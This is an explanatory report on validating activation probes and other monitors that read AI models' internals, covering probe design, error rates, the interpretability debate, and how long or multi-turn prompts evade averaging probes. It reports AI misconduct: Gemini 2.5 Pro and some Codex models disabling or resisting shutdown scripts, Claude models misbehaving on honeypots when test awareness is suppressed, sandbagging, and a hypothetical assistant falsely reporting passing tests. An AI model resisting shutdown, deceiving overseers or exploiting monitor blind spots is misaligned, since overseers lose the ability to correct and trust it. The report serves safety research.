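# Validating monitors that read an AI system's internal representations

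## What is an activation monitor, and what does it mean to validate one?

An activation monitor is a detector that reads an AI model's internal state instead of its input or output text. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The monitor turns these numbers into a score or an alarm for some property, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, an instruction hidden in a web page that the model has begun to follow, or an intent to deceive the user. Activation monitors are appealing partly because they cost less than having a second language model check every conversation. The second model can double the cost of running the first, whereas the activations already exist once the first model has processed the text, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

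Interest in activation monitoring has also grown because a rival method has weakened. Many developers monitor a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. But OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra's chain of thought gives a monitor less useful information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it is investigating alternatives, including activation monitoring.

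### From activations to an alarm

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers per token, so a prompt of 500 tokens yields 500 vectors at every layer. In a large model each vector has thousands of entries, and an individual entry may not mean anything to a person. A monitor often uses vectors from just one layer, and Kramár and colleagues used a layer in the middle of the stack.

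The most common kind of activation monitor is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label. The simplest version is linear. It consists of a weight vector $w$, as long as the activation vectors, and one extra number $b$. Given a text of $n$ tokens with activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the probe multiplies each activation vector with $w$ entry by entry, adds up the products (this is the dot product), and averages the results over the tokens:

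$$f(X) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

It then adds $b$ and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(f(X) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the monitor raises an alarm. The developer then decides how to respond, for example by blocking the answer, passing the text to a classifier that uses more compute, or sending it to a person.

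A toy case with three tokens and two dimensions shows the whole calculation. Let $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$.

| Token | Activation | Dot product with $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −1 |
| 3 | (3, 1) | 5 |

The dot products add up to 6, so their average is 2. Adding $b$ gives 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73. The monitor raises an alarm if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.8.

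Developers usually find the weights by collecting texts, labelling each one as having the property or lacking it, and running an optimisation routine that adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. A quicker method is to average the activations over examples of each kind and use the difference between the two averages as $w$. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built this way from pairs of prompts. In one pair, a person asks the assistant whether it is doing something dangerous, and the assistant answers yes in the first prompt and no in the second.

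The target property is whatever the monitor is supposed to detect, such as cyberattacks or lies. It is specified only by the labeled examples, not by the formula. If the probe predicts the labels well on texts held out of training, researchers call the property decodable from the activations. But Barez and colleagues note that a probe can succeed by picking up some other feature that accompanies the target property, and that the model may never use the decoded information.

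Averaging over tokens can hide a signal that only a few tokens carry. Suppose that in the toy case nine more tokens follow the first three, and each has a dot product of 0 with $w$. The sum is still 6, but the average falls to 0.5 and the score to about 0.38. That is below the alarm threshold of 0.5, so the monitor no longer raises an alarm, although the three tokens that triggered it are still there. Attention probes address this by learning to weight each token based on the activations, so that a few informative tokens can dominate the score of a long text.

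Two other kinds of monitor differ more from a linear probe. The first uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The monitor's score is the strength of one or more of those features. The second is a language model trained to take activations as input and describe their content in words, as in LatentQA and Activation Oracles. Its output is easy to read, but the model may reconstruct the original prompt from the activations and then guess a plausible explanation, as a person could have done from the transcript.

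### Counting the errors

Take fourteen requests, four of them harmful and ten harmless, and suppose that a probe gives the harmful ones scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Of the harmless ones, one scores 0.7, one scores 0.3 and the other eight score below 0.3. With the threshold at 0.5, the results fall into four cells, which together make up a confusion table:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
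| Harmful (4) | 3 | 1 |
| Harmless (10) | 1 | 9 |

The true positive rate is the share of harmful requests that raise an alarm, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that raise one, here 1 out of 10, or 10%. Some researchers, including Kramár and colleagues, report the false negative rate, the share of harmful requests that the monitor misses. This is 100% minus the true positive rate, or 25% here.

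Both rates depend on the threshold. At 0.25, the monitor would catch all four harmful requests but would also raise two false alarms out of ten. At 0.75, it would raise no false alarms but would catch only two of the four harmful requests.

Researchers often summarize a monitor's performance with a single number that does not depend on the threshold, usually the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly picked harmful request scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one, with ties counting half. The example has 4 × 10 = 40 such pairs. The requests at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all ten harmless ones, the request at 0.6 scores higher than nine, and the request at 0.3 scores higher than eight and ties with one. The total is 37.5 out of 40, an AUROC of about 0.94. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking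 would give 1. MacDiarmid and colleagues' detector reached an AUROC above 0.99 on a sleeper agent, a model with a hidden policy of misbehaving when a trigger appears in the prompt. AUROC measures only ranking, so anyone using a monitor as an alarm still has to choose a threshold.

### Built as specified, or fit for its use

Engineers distinguish verification from validation, though everyday speech calls both "testing". The terms come from ISO 9000:2015, an international standard on quality management, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has adopted them. NIST's glossary defines verification as confirmation by objective evidence "that specified requirements have been fulfilled". NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines validation as confirmation by objective evidence that "the requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled".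 Verification checks a system against its written specification, while validation checks it against the requirements of the job it is meant to do. Electropedia (2024), the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, explains that verification gives confidence that the builders built the system correctly to its specification.

For a probe, verification would include checking that the software uses the right layer, averages over the right tokens and applies the threshold that the team agreed on. It might also include a performance figure, if the specification contains one. Suppose that a specification demands an AUROC of 0.95 on a fixed set of short prompts, and the probe reaches 0.97. The team has then verified it. If the users of the product paste in whole code repositories, the team has not yet validated it, because the evidence concerns short prompts and the use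 involves long ones. NIST makes the same demand in general terms: measurements of accuracy should come with realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. (NIST is revising the framework that contains this passage, so the details may change.)

A probe can therefore be validated only for a particular use, not in general. In this report, an intended use has four parts: the target property, the population of texts or conversations in which the monitor will operate, the decision that depends on the alarm, and an error budget, meaning how many misses and false alarms the operator can tolerate. The error budget depends on the operator's priorities, so it cannot be derived from the data alone. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their probes, they gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, and 25 times the weight of false alarms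 on harmless questions about cybersecurity. An operator whose system has few users, and for whom one miss could be ruinous, might well give misses more weight than false alarms. The same probe, with the same scores, could therefore be acceptable to one operator and not to the other.

*Requirements on Interpretation Tools for AI Systems* (Haufe, 2025), a short preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes requirements for the technical standards under the European Union's AI Act. It defines an "interpretation tool" as anything that provides information about an AI system beyond the system's output and technical documentation. Its examples are uncertainty estimates and so-called explainable AI, not activation monitors, but the definition clearly covers monitors. The provider of such a tool would have to state its purpose, define exactly what its output means, and give a sound argument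 linking the output to the purpose. The provider would also have to report two separate measures of accuracy, one for how well the tool provides correct information and one for how well it serves its intended purpose.

A monitor can fail at its purpose even when its probe provides accurate information. For example, a probe might accurately detect requests that resemble those experts labelled as attacks, in a monitor meant to keep attackers from getting help. If a reviewer sees the alarms only the next morning, after the model has answered, the monitor doesn't stop any attackers. The same arrangement might be adequate if the purpose were to find and ban abusive accounts. A test set of labelled prompts measures how accurate the probe's information is. Whether the monitor achieves its purpose also depends on everything around the probe, including the threshold, the speed of the response and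 what people do when an alarm arrives.

Haufe's list is stricter than the ISO definition in one respect, because it also requires a detector's output to correspond to a well-defined property of the AI system. Under ISO's wording, a detector could qualify on its track record alone, if that record is objective and relevant to the intended use. A score that reliably identifies bad cases for reasons nobody can state might therefore meet the ISO definition but would be unlikely to meet Haufe's.

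### A request that people can read and an intent that they cannot

When a monitor screens requests for cyber misuse, the property it targets belongs to the text of the request, so a specialist can read the request and say whether it asks for help with an attack. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts curate and label prompts of this kind. Some were harmful requests, such as how to carry out an SQL injection, which attacks a database through its input fields. Others were harmless questions that look similar on the surface, such as how intruders broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

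The labels can be disputed. A student and an attacker can ask about SQL injection in the same words, and Kramár and colleagues suspect that some errors in their own labels lower the measured performance. Developers can address such disputes by writing a policy for what counts as misuse, having several experts apply it to the same prompts, and measuring how often they agree. This kind of property can be checked without examining the model's internals. The same is often true of whether a model followed an instruction planted in a document, since the instruction and the model's later actions both appear in the record.

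For a monitor for deceptive intent, the population might be a coding assistant's work sessions, and the decision might be whether to halt a session and call an engineer. If the assistant reports that all tests passed when two of them failed, anyone with the log can see that the report is false, but not why the assistant made it. The assistant may have misread the test output, produced the phrase that usually comes at this point in a report, or represented the failure internally and reported success to get its work accepted. Only the last is deception in the sense that the monitor is meant to detect, and it differs from the others by a state inside the model that no one can observe by reading the log.

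OpenAI faces the same difficulty with sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. According to OpenAI, it is hard for a monitor to tell conclusively from a model's actions alone whether a poor result was intentional or due to a lack of ability. The model sometimes settles the question by writing its reasons in its chain of thought, but activation monitors are most needed for the cases where it doesn't.

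Nobody knows which sessions involve deceptive intent, so developers can't count the sessions with and without it, and they need those counts to calculate a monitor's true and false positive rates. They can instead test for a property that they can check, for example by telling a model to lie and training a probe on the result. They can then fill in a confusion table for instructed lies. Applying the results to unprompted deception requires a further argument that it shares with instructed lies whatever the probe responds to, and the table contains no evidence for that.

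## Must a monitor be understood before it can be relied on?

A developer who expects a probe trained on instructed lies to catch unprompted ones needs a reason beyond the probe's test results. An explanation of the mechanism could provide one if it showed what the probe responds to and what role that plays in producing a lie. Researchers disagree about whether to wait for such an explanation. The disagreement became prominent in December 2025, when a leading team in interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, announced that it no longer aimed for full understanding.

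### Judging a method by its results

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team tries to explain a model's behaviour through the computations of its parts. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team gave up the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. It now measures its progress by how well its methods do on "proxy tasks", which researchers can score today in place of a goal they cannot yet test. If the goal is to detect deception by future AI systems, a proxy task might be to catch current models lying when a user asks whether they faked a test.

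Applied to monitors, the team's case has four premises:

1. The systems that matter most do not exist yet, so nobody can test a method on them.
2. Success on a well-chosen task with today's models is the best available evidence of how a method will perform later.
3. Complete understanding of a large model is out of reach for now.
4. Methods that rest on partial understanding already work on tasks that matter.

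If these hold, developers should judge a monitor by its measured success, without waiting for an explanation of it. The team adds a working rule, "method minimalism", under which developers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought or training a probe, and use complicated ones only when those fail.

Several obstacles support the claim that complete understanding is out of reach. For instance, models use the same numbers to represent many concepts, and when a researcher disables one component, others can take over its work, which makes the result harder to interpret. Neel Nanda, who helped found the field and whose team wrote the post, sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him. Nanda's pessimism carries some weight because he once hoped such understanding was possible,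 but it is a forecast, and his team allows that the ambitious approach could still succeed with enough time and investment.

For monitors, the team's most useful evidence comes from a disappointment. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Researchers measured progress partly by how closely the activations that these networks rewrote matched the originals. The match improved, but it was unclear what a given error meant for the usefulness of the tool. The team also made a prediction it could test, that a probe built from interpretable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe. By and large it didn't. (Nguyen and colleagues found a partial exception in detectors of personal information, though even there the ordinary approach won on English-only data.)

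This result counts against the hope that people can trust a monitor in new conditions if they can read it. It counts less against the value of understanding, because a feature's label summarizes the texts that activate it, and a researcher can know the label without knowing how the model computes or uses the feature.

Simple methods can also settle questions that seem to require examining a model's internals. In one of the team's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that a shutdown would happen before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The team read the chain of thought and concluded that the model was confused, because it could not both finish the task and comply. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. Palisade, another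 research group, later found that some Codex models still occasionally resist under that instruction, so the explanation may not apply to other models. The method also works only where the chain of thought is informative.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose a similar standard for the whole field. They call work actionable if it leads people to make decisions outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. They rate how precisely the work specifies an action and how much evidence shows that the action helps. A probe that sends suspicious requests to a reviewer specifies its action precisely enough, but showing that the action helps is harder. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to compare their methods with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, and they call comparing interpretability methods only with each other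 "grading on a curve". They also ask whether a finding holds across models and settings. They do not require every project to have an immediate practical benefit.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Google DeepMind's main example of success with partial understanding involves steering, which means adding or subtracting a vector in a model's activations to change its behaviour. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misconduct had fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, the model misbehaved roughly 8% of the time.

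Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* supports the outline of this story, but it does not support reading 8% as the model's true rate of misconduct. The researchers tried 14 vectors. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, for example one that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real one. The vector is the difference between the activations on the last tokens of the two prompts.

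Steering against any of the 14 made the model mention testing less often. Its effect on misconduct depended on the vector and on the set of scenarios:

| Scenarios | Mentioned testing, unsteered | Misbehaved, unsteered | Misbehaved, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
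| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8% to 9% figure is the highest rate any vector produced on the honeypots, where most vectors produced 1% to 5% or nothing. The researchers had also tuned the steering strength to produce the largest visible effect that left the model coherent. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots without any steering, and on over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it was aware of being tested, and that it was also probably fairly well aligned.

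A control experiment makes the effect more credible. When the researchers steered with ten randomly chosen features at the same strength, the model never misbehaved, so the strength of the steering alone does not explain the misconduct. But the vectors that caused misconduct might have mixed evaluation awareness with something closer to ethics, in which case subtracting them could have created the misconduct instead of uncovering it. Anthropic thought this less likely because the prompts used to produce the vectors do not mention good or bad behaviour, but it could not rule this out and said it did not yet understand the mechanism.

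The experiment therefore supports the pragmatists, but more narrowly than they claim. The researchers could see that steering changed the model's behaviour, which was enough to show that a score of 0% needed further checking. To conclude that the model would behave this way in real use, they would need to understand what the vector represents.

They also tried four of the autoencoder features as detectors. On 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, the features only weakly separated misconduct from good conduct among the responses that did not mention testing. Steering against the same features could change the model's behaviour, but the features were poor monitors of it. In its assessment of a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use. It also found that the model mentioned testing significantly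 more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

### Paying for understanding later

Critics of the pragmatic approach argue that a developer who builds a monitor without understanding it still needs that understanding to validate it. Scoring a deception probe may require knowing the model's internal state, which is what the probe was supposed to reveal. A developer who instead tests the probe on lies the model was told to tell, or on a model trained to misbehave, has to assume that the probe isn't reacting to the instruction or the training.

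This argument depends on its premise about labels, so it applies only where researchers cannot determine the label from the output text. In at least one version of the criticism, the critics accept probes for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. Even for deception, they concede that extensive evidence from behaviour might be enough. The Gemini experiment is a small example of such evidence. When the researchers changed one instruction, the resistance disappeared, so they learned something about its cause without reading any activations. The critics have shown that validation is demanding, but not that it requires an account of the mechanism.

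Defenders of the pragmatic approach reply that mechanistic work has the same problem. Researchers usually label a sparse autoencoder's features by looking at the texts that activate them, and the resulting explanations of behaviour leave out a great deal, so someone still has to check those explanations against what the model does. Defenders also point to uses that need less certainty, such as blocking the actions that a probe scores as riskiest. A developer can test the probe on models trained to misbehave and then deploy it without any way to check it in production. Deploying it this way is uncomfortable, but probably reduces risk compared with having no probe, as long as the probe is added to existing safeguards. If a company cuts back human review because it has a probe, the risk could go up.

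A proxy task can also stop tracking the goal it stands for without anyone noticing. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly endorses the pragmatic approach, calls this the approach's main risk and says that the proxy is more likely to drift from the goal the harder people optimize for it. Google DeepMind gives the same warning, using the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" and so does well on a benchmark while missing strategic deception.

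Selecting probes by their benchmark scores makes this worse. Suppose that 90% of the lies in a benchmark contain an explicit admission, but only 10% of the lies in real use do. Probe A catches every lie with an admission and no others, while probe B catches 70% of both kinds. On the benchmark, A catches 90% of the lies and B catches 70%, so the team picks A. In use, A catches only 10% and B still catches 70%. The team would have overestimated A even if it had tested no other probe, but selecting on the benchmark also led it to pick the worse of the two.

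The team's remedy is to keep attacking its own proxy tasks, test on different data, and replace any task that no longer serves the goal. This can work well for harmful requests, because experts can label a fresh sample of real traffic and see how much the probe misses. But there may be no sample that anyone can label for deceptive intent. Attacks on the benchmark can still reveal weaknesses, but only the kinds that testers think of and know how to construct.

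Even people who support the pragmatic approach disagree about which proxy to use. One reader, commenting on Google DeepMind's post, discussed prefill attacks, in which a researcher writes the opening words of the model's answer to draw out something it would otherwise withhold. These attacks may work today because current models are unaware of them. The reader recommended testing them on a model deliberately made aware of them, since future models are likely to be. The DeepMind team is warier of artificial models, because a method can succeed by relying on quirks that real systems lack. Anyone testing a deception probe faces the same choice. They can use lies that current models tell unprompted, which are hard to confirm as lies, or a model built to lie, whose lies are already labeled but may not resemble those of any real system.

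Another critic, Yogesh, objects to pragmatism's effect on research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that understanding a model and improving a safety metric are separate achievements, and that researchers should commit to one or the other. Work that uses a model's internals takes extra resources, yet under the pragmatic approach it has to compete with less demanding methods that ignore the internals. Projects that improve the metric survive, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. His main example is a tool in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers acknowledge that they cannot trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the tool might describe structure that isn't there.

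The objection matters to anyone who treats such a description as an account of what the model was thinking, but less to an operator who wants an alarm for cyberattacks and has checked the alarms against expert labels. Google DeepMind also denies that the two aims must be separate, because a proxy task can measure understanding. In a study by Marks and colleagues, one group of researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to find it. Google DeepMind counts this as a test of understanding, but admits that it was easier because the searchers had a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

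### Claims about mechanism that could turn out wrong

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that understanding a model's mechanism can help evaluate it. Two models can behave identically on a test even though one reasons soundly and the other uses a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. An account of the mechanism could tell them apart, but Lee and colleagues accept it as evidence only if it is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Falsifiable means that a targeted test could prove the account wrong. Reproducible means that repeated runs identify the same mechanism and that the account still holds when the inputs change. Predictive means that the account states in advance what should happen under specified conditions.

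Many published findings fall short. Kissane and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to identify a refusal feature from activations on chat-formatted text, but the feature failed to generalize when the model processed web text. A monitor built on such a feature might work in a chat product but fail in an agent that mostly reads web pages.

Lee and colleagues explain the underlying problem with an invented case from machine translation. A model translates "the doctor" into Spanish as *el doctor*, the masculine form, although the English sentence does not give the doctor's sex. Researchers find a neuron that controls the choice of *el* and want to know whether it responds to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men. In the model's training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so both readings fit:

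| Person in the sentence | In the training data? | If the neuron responds to doctors | If it responds to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | Yes | Active | Active |
| Woman who is not a doctor | Yes | Inactive | Inactive |
| Female doctor | No | Active | Inactive |
| Man who is not a doctor | No | Inactive | Active |

More data of the first two kinds would not help. The researchers need examples of female doctors or men in other jobs, because the two interpretations make different predictions only for those cases. A probe trained on instructed lies has the same ambiguity, since every lie in its training data comes with an instruction to lie.

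A shortcut in the data does not prove that a model uses it, though. Lee and colleagues discuss natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers discovered that models could often answer correctly on popular datasets after seeing only one of the two sentences, so a high score might be weak evidence that a model could do the task. But Srikanth and Rudinger found in 2022 that models trained on both sentences do not necessarily rely on the one-sentence shortcuts.

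Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their three standards and find that none meets all of them. They count probing as reproducible, but give it only a "maybe" for falsifiability and for prediction. These ratings are judgements in a position paper, not measurements, and they concern what a method reveals about a model. A claim about a monitor's performance can meet the same standards without explaining the mechanism. For example, if a company predicts that its probe will catch at least 80% of attacks in next month's traffic, with false alarms on no more than 1% of harmless requests, other people can repeat the measurement and the prediction can fail. An explanation of the mechanism could add predictions about cases that no one has sampled.

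The Sonnet 4.5 experiment partly meets the standards. It was falsifiable, because the random features could have produced as much misconduct but did not. The steering consistently reduced talk of testing, but it increased misconduct on only some sets of scenarios. Several different vectors also had similar effects, so it is unclear which of them, if any, captures the real mechanism. Lee and colleagues call this underdetermination and find it throughout current work on interventions. Google DeepMind has a similar standard to theirs. It accepts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, and prefers predictions about behaviour to claims phrased only in interpretability terms.

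### What an alarm can support, and what silence can

Part of the remaining dispute is about what it means to rely on a monitor. Suppose a deception probe raises an alarm during a coding assistant's session. An engineer can compare the assistant's report with the test output, rerun the session with different instructions, and perhaps find evidence that doesn't depend on the probe. The alarm only has to be worth investigating, and a record of past alarms can show whether it usually is.

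If a deception probe flags nothing, nobody investigates. A company that cites the lack of flags as evidence that its model is not deceiving anyone is assuming that the probe would have flagged any form of deception. Tests on known kinds of lies cannot establish that for unknown kinds. Orgad and colleagues emphasize practical results, but they doubt that anyone could credibly claim that a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions. They also say that using interpretability to verify the absence of dangerous mechanisms is largely unsolved, even for models with public weights. A developer who shares Nanda's forecast should therefore treat the lack of flags as weak evidence, and keep safeguards that would still work if the probe missed every case.

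## How well do monitors detect under the conditions of use?

Experts can label harmful requests, so a test can directly measure how well a monitor screens for them, provided the test prompts resemble the traffic the monitor will face. Realistic prompts take effort to assemble. Short prompts are the easiest to collect and train on, but real requests can be very long, or the user's intent may become clear only after several turns of conversation.

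### Testing on prompts unlike the training data

Kramár and colleagues built their probes to screen requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for cyber misuse. They arranged their data so that the test would include several kinds of prompt that the probes had never met:

| Kind of prompt | Training the probe | Choosing the threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, short, ordinary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless, short, about cybersecurity | Yes | No | Yes |
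| Harmless, several turns, about cybersecurity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless, very long, ordinary code | No | No | Yes |
| Attack, short | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attack, several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attack, very long | No | No | Yes |
| Attack, known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Attack, automated red teaming | No | No | Yes |

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to get past a safeguard. Machine-learning researchers call the data in the third column the validation set. "Validation" has a narrower meaning there than it does in validating a monitor for its use.

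Even in a row with three "yes" entries, the prompts differ between columns. The ordinary prompts for training came from one Google product, and those for the other two columns came from another. The prompts used to choose the threshold included no coding questions, while the test prompts were all coding questions. The training set was also small, with about 3,200 examples, only 41 of which were attacks spread over several turns.

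Kramár and colleagues made the long harmless prompts by surrounding ordinary coding requests with code from public repositories. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made the long attacks in a similar way from harmful requests, but discarded 1,711 of the 2,147 because the requests inside them also appeared in the short training data and a probe might have recognised them.

The results below compare four probes with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify each request from its text. The probes differ only in how they combine information across tokens, except that the linear probe is also a simpler classifier.

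| Test set | Linear probe, average | Attention probe | Attention probe, maximum | Rolling-window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | | |
| Short, ordinary | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short, cybersecurity | 11% | 10% | 17% | 6.7% | 14% |
| Several turns, cybersecurity | 8.2% | 3.3% | 70% | 11% | 20% |
| Very long, ordinary | 0.5% | 0.0% | 44% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
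| **Missed attacks** | | | | | |
| Short | 14% | 10% | 8.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Several turns | 63% | 36% | 2.7% | 26% | 14% |
| Very long | 99% | 88% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red teaming | 48% | 43% | 3.9% | 42% | 21% |
| **Weighted error** | 6.2% | 3.5% | 22% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

On short prompts, the attention probe misses one attack in ten and almost never raises an alarm on ordinary requests. On very long prompts, it misses 88% of attacks. It raises no false alarms on long harmless prompts, but this is not reassuring because it hardly ever raises an alarm on long prompts at all. Testing only on short prompts would not have revealed this problem.

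### Why long prompts defeat an average

An attention probe first passes each token's activation vector through a small neural network, giving a new vector $y_j$ for token $j$. Each of its "heads" has two learned vectors, $q$ and $v$. The product $v \cdot y_j$ is the token's vote on whether the prompt is an attack, and $e^{q \cdot y_j}$ is the raw weight of that vote. The head's output is the weighted average of the votes, and the probe adds up the outputs of its heads:

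$$f_{\text{attention}} = \sum_{h} \frac{\sum_{j} e^{q_h \cdot y_j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j} e^{q_h \cdot y_j}}$$

The denominator grows with the length of the prompt. Suppose that one token from an attack has a raw weight of 3,000 and a vote of 10, while every other token has a raw weight of 1 and a vote of −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the attack token holds 75% of the total weight, and the head's output is about 7.3. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same token holds 0.3% of the weight, and the output falls to about −0.96. The attack token's raw weight is the same in both prompts, but the combined weight of the harmless tokens is much larger in the longer one.

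Kramár and colleagues' remedy, which they call MultiMax, replaces the weighted average with the highest vote in each head:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h} \max_{j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

In the example, the output is 10 for both lengths. When they applied this rule to a probe they had trained with ordinary attention, the probe caught every long attack in the test.

It also raised false alarms on 44% of the long harmless prompts. A maximum depends only on the highest-scoring token, and a longer prompt has more chances to contain a harmless token that scores high. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of pushing the score over the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt would raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt would raise one 59% of the time.

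The rolling-window probe computes the attention-weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. This makes one odd token less likely to trigger an alarm, while a short passage from an attack can still determine the score of a very long prompt. The probe missed 3% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, although it was trained only on short prompts.

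Training on long prompts also works. An ordinary attention probe trained this way missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but the training cost 22 times as much because the activations for such prompts do not fit in the chips' memory. Neither remedy helped much against attacks spread over several turns. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of these attacks, and the probe trained on long prompts missed 29%.

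A test without distribution shift would have favoured a different probe design. Kramár and colleagues also tested their probes on public datasets for tasks such as classifying news and ethical judgements, using a smaller open model, Gemma 2 9B. The training and test data came from the same distribution, and the plain attention probe did as well as any other, with a median AUROC of about 0.98.

The shift also makes it harder to choose between runs of the same design. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the run that did best on the data used to choose the threshold. Another run often did much better on the test. The threshold data contained only short prompts, so they were a poor guide to how each run would perform on other kinds of prompt. The team also searched about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language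 model repeatedly rewrites programs, and found one roughly as good as the rolling-window probe. But the search used feedback from some long prompts, so the design's success on long prompts is weaker evidence that it generalises.

### Probes against language models

Kramár and colleagues' results suggest that the best probes perform about as well as the larger language models they tried, for less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They write that one variant of the rolling-window probe, which uses single tokens instead of windows once it is in operation, outperforms all the language models. But in their table, the variant's weighted error of 2.50% is higher than that of Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%), and lower only than that of the smaller Flash Lite (3.71%). The error bars are wide, so the differences between the variant and the two larger models may not be meaningful.

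Even the monitors' ranking depends on the weight given to missed attacks. The totals in the table match a weight of 2 for each kind of missed attack, although Kramár and colleagues give the weight as 5. With a weight of 5, Flash would still have the lowest total, at about 3.1%, but the probe variant (about 3.6%) would overtake Pro (about 4.1%).

The separate error rates are more useful to an operator than any total. The rolling-window probe beats Flash on long attacks and known jailbreaks, and raises about half as many false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. Flash misses about half as many attacks as the probe in multi-turn conversations and automated red teaming. An operator who expects mostly single long requests would therefore choose differently from one who runs a chat service.

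### Sending the uncertain cases to a language model

Probes and language models make different mistakes, so an operator can combine them in a cascade. The probe scores every prompt, and the operator sets two thresholds. A score at or below the lower threshold means no alarm, a score at or above the upper one means an alarm, and the language model decides any prompt in between.

Kramár and colleagues' method chooses the thresholds by starting with every prompt assigned to the language model. It then sorts the prompts by probe score and reassigns them to the probe from both ends, where the scores are most extreme. Each reassigned prompt saves one call to the language model and may add an error, or remove one if the probe is right and the language model is wrong. At every step, the method picks the end that increases error less per call saved. The resulting curve shows the lowest error available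 for each number of language model calls.

The best cascade of a probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. Almost all of the saving comes from sending few prompts to Flash. If Flash costs 1 unit per prompt and receives 2% of prompts, the average cost is about 0.02 units, because the probe adds very little. Kramár and colleagues give the actual share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in the main text but about 3% in an appendix. For prompts of similar length, 8% would mean a cost of about one twelfth, so one fiftieth fits the lower figure better.

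The cascade's advantage in accuracy is less certain. The confidence intervals of most cascades overlap, and Kramár and colleagues found the best operating points by sweeping the thresholds on the test data. They argue that this does little harm because only one quantity varies, but it could still make the best point look slightly better than it would on new data. They also found that cascades using Flash outperformed those using Pro at every cost, so the larger model brought no benefit.

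A cascade cannot correct the probe's confident misses, because attacks that score below the lower threshold never reach the language model. A team that put the averaging linear probe in front of an excellent language-model classifier might miss nearly all the long attacks unless it lowered the threshold a great deal. Validating a cascade therefore requires measuring how many attacks the probe scores below that threshold, as well as how well the second stage performs on the prompts it receives.

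### Conversations with high stakes

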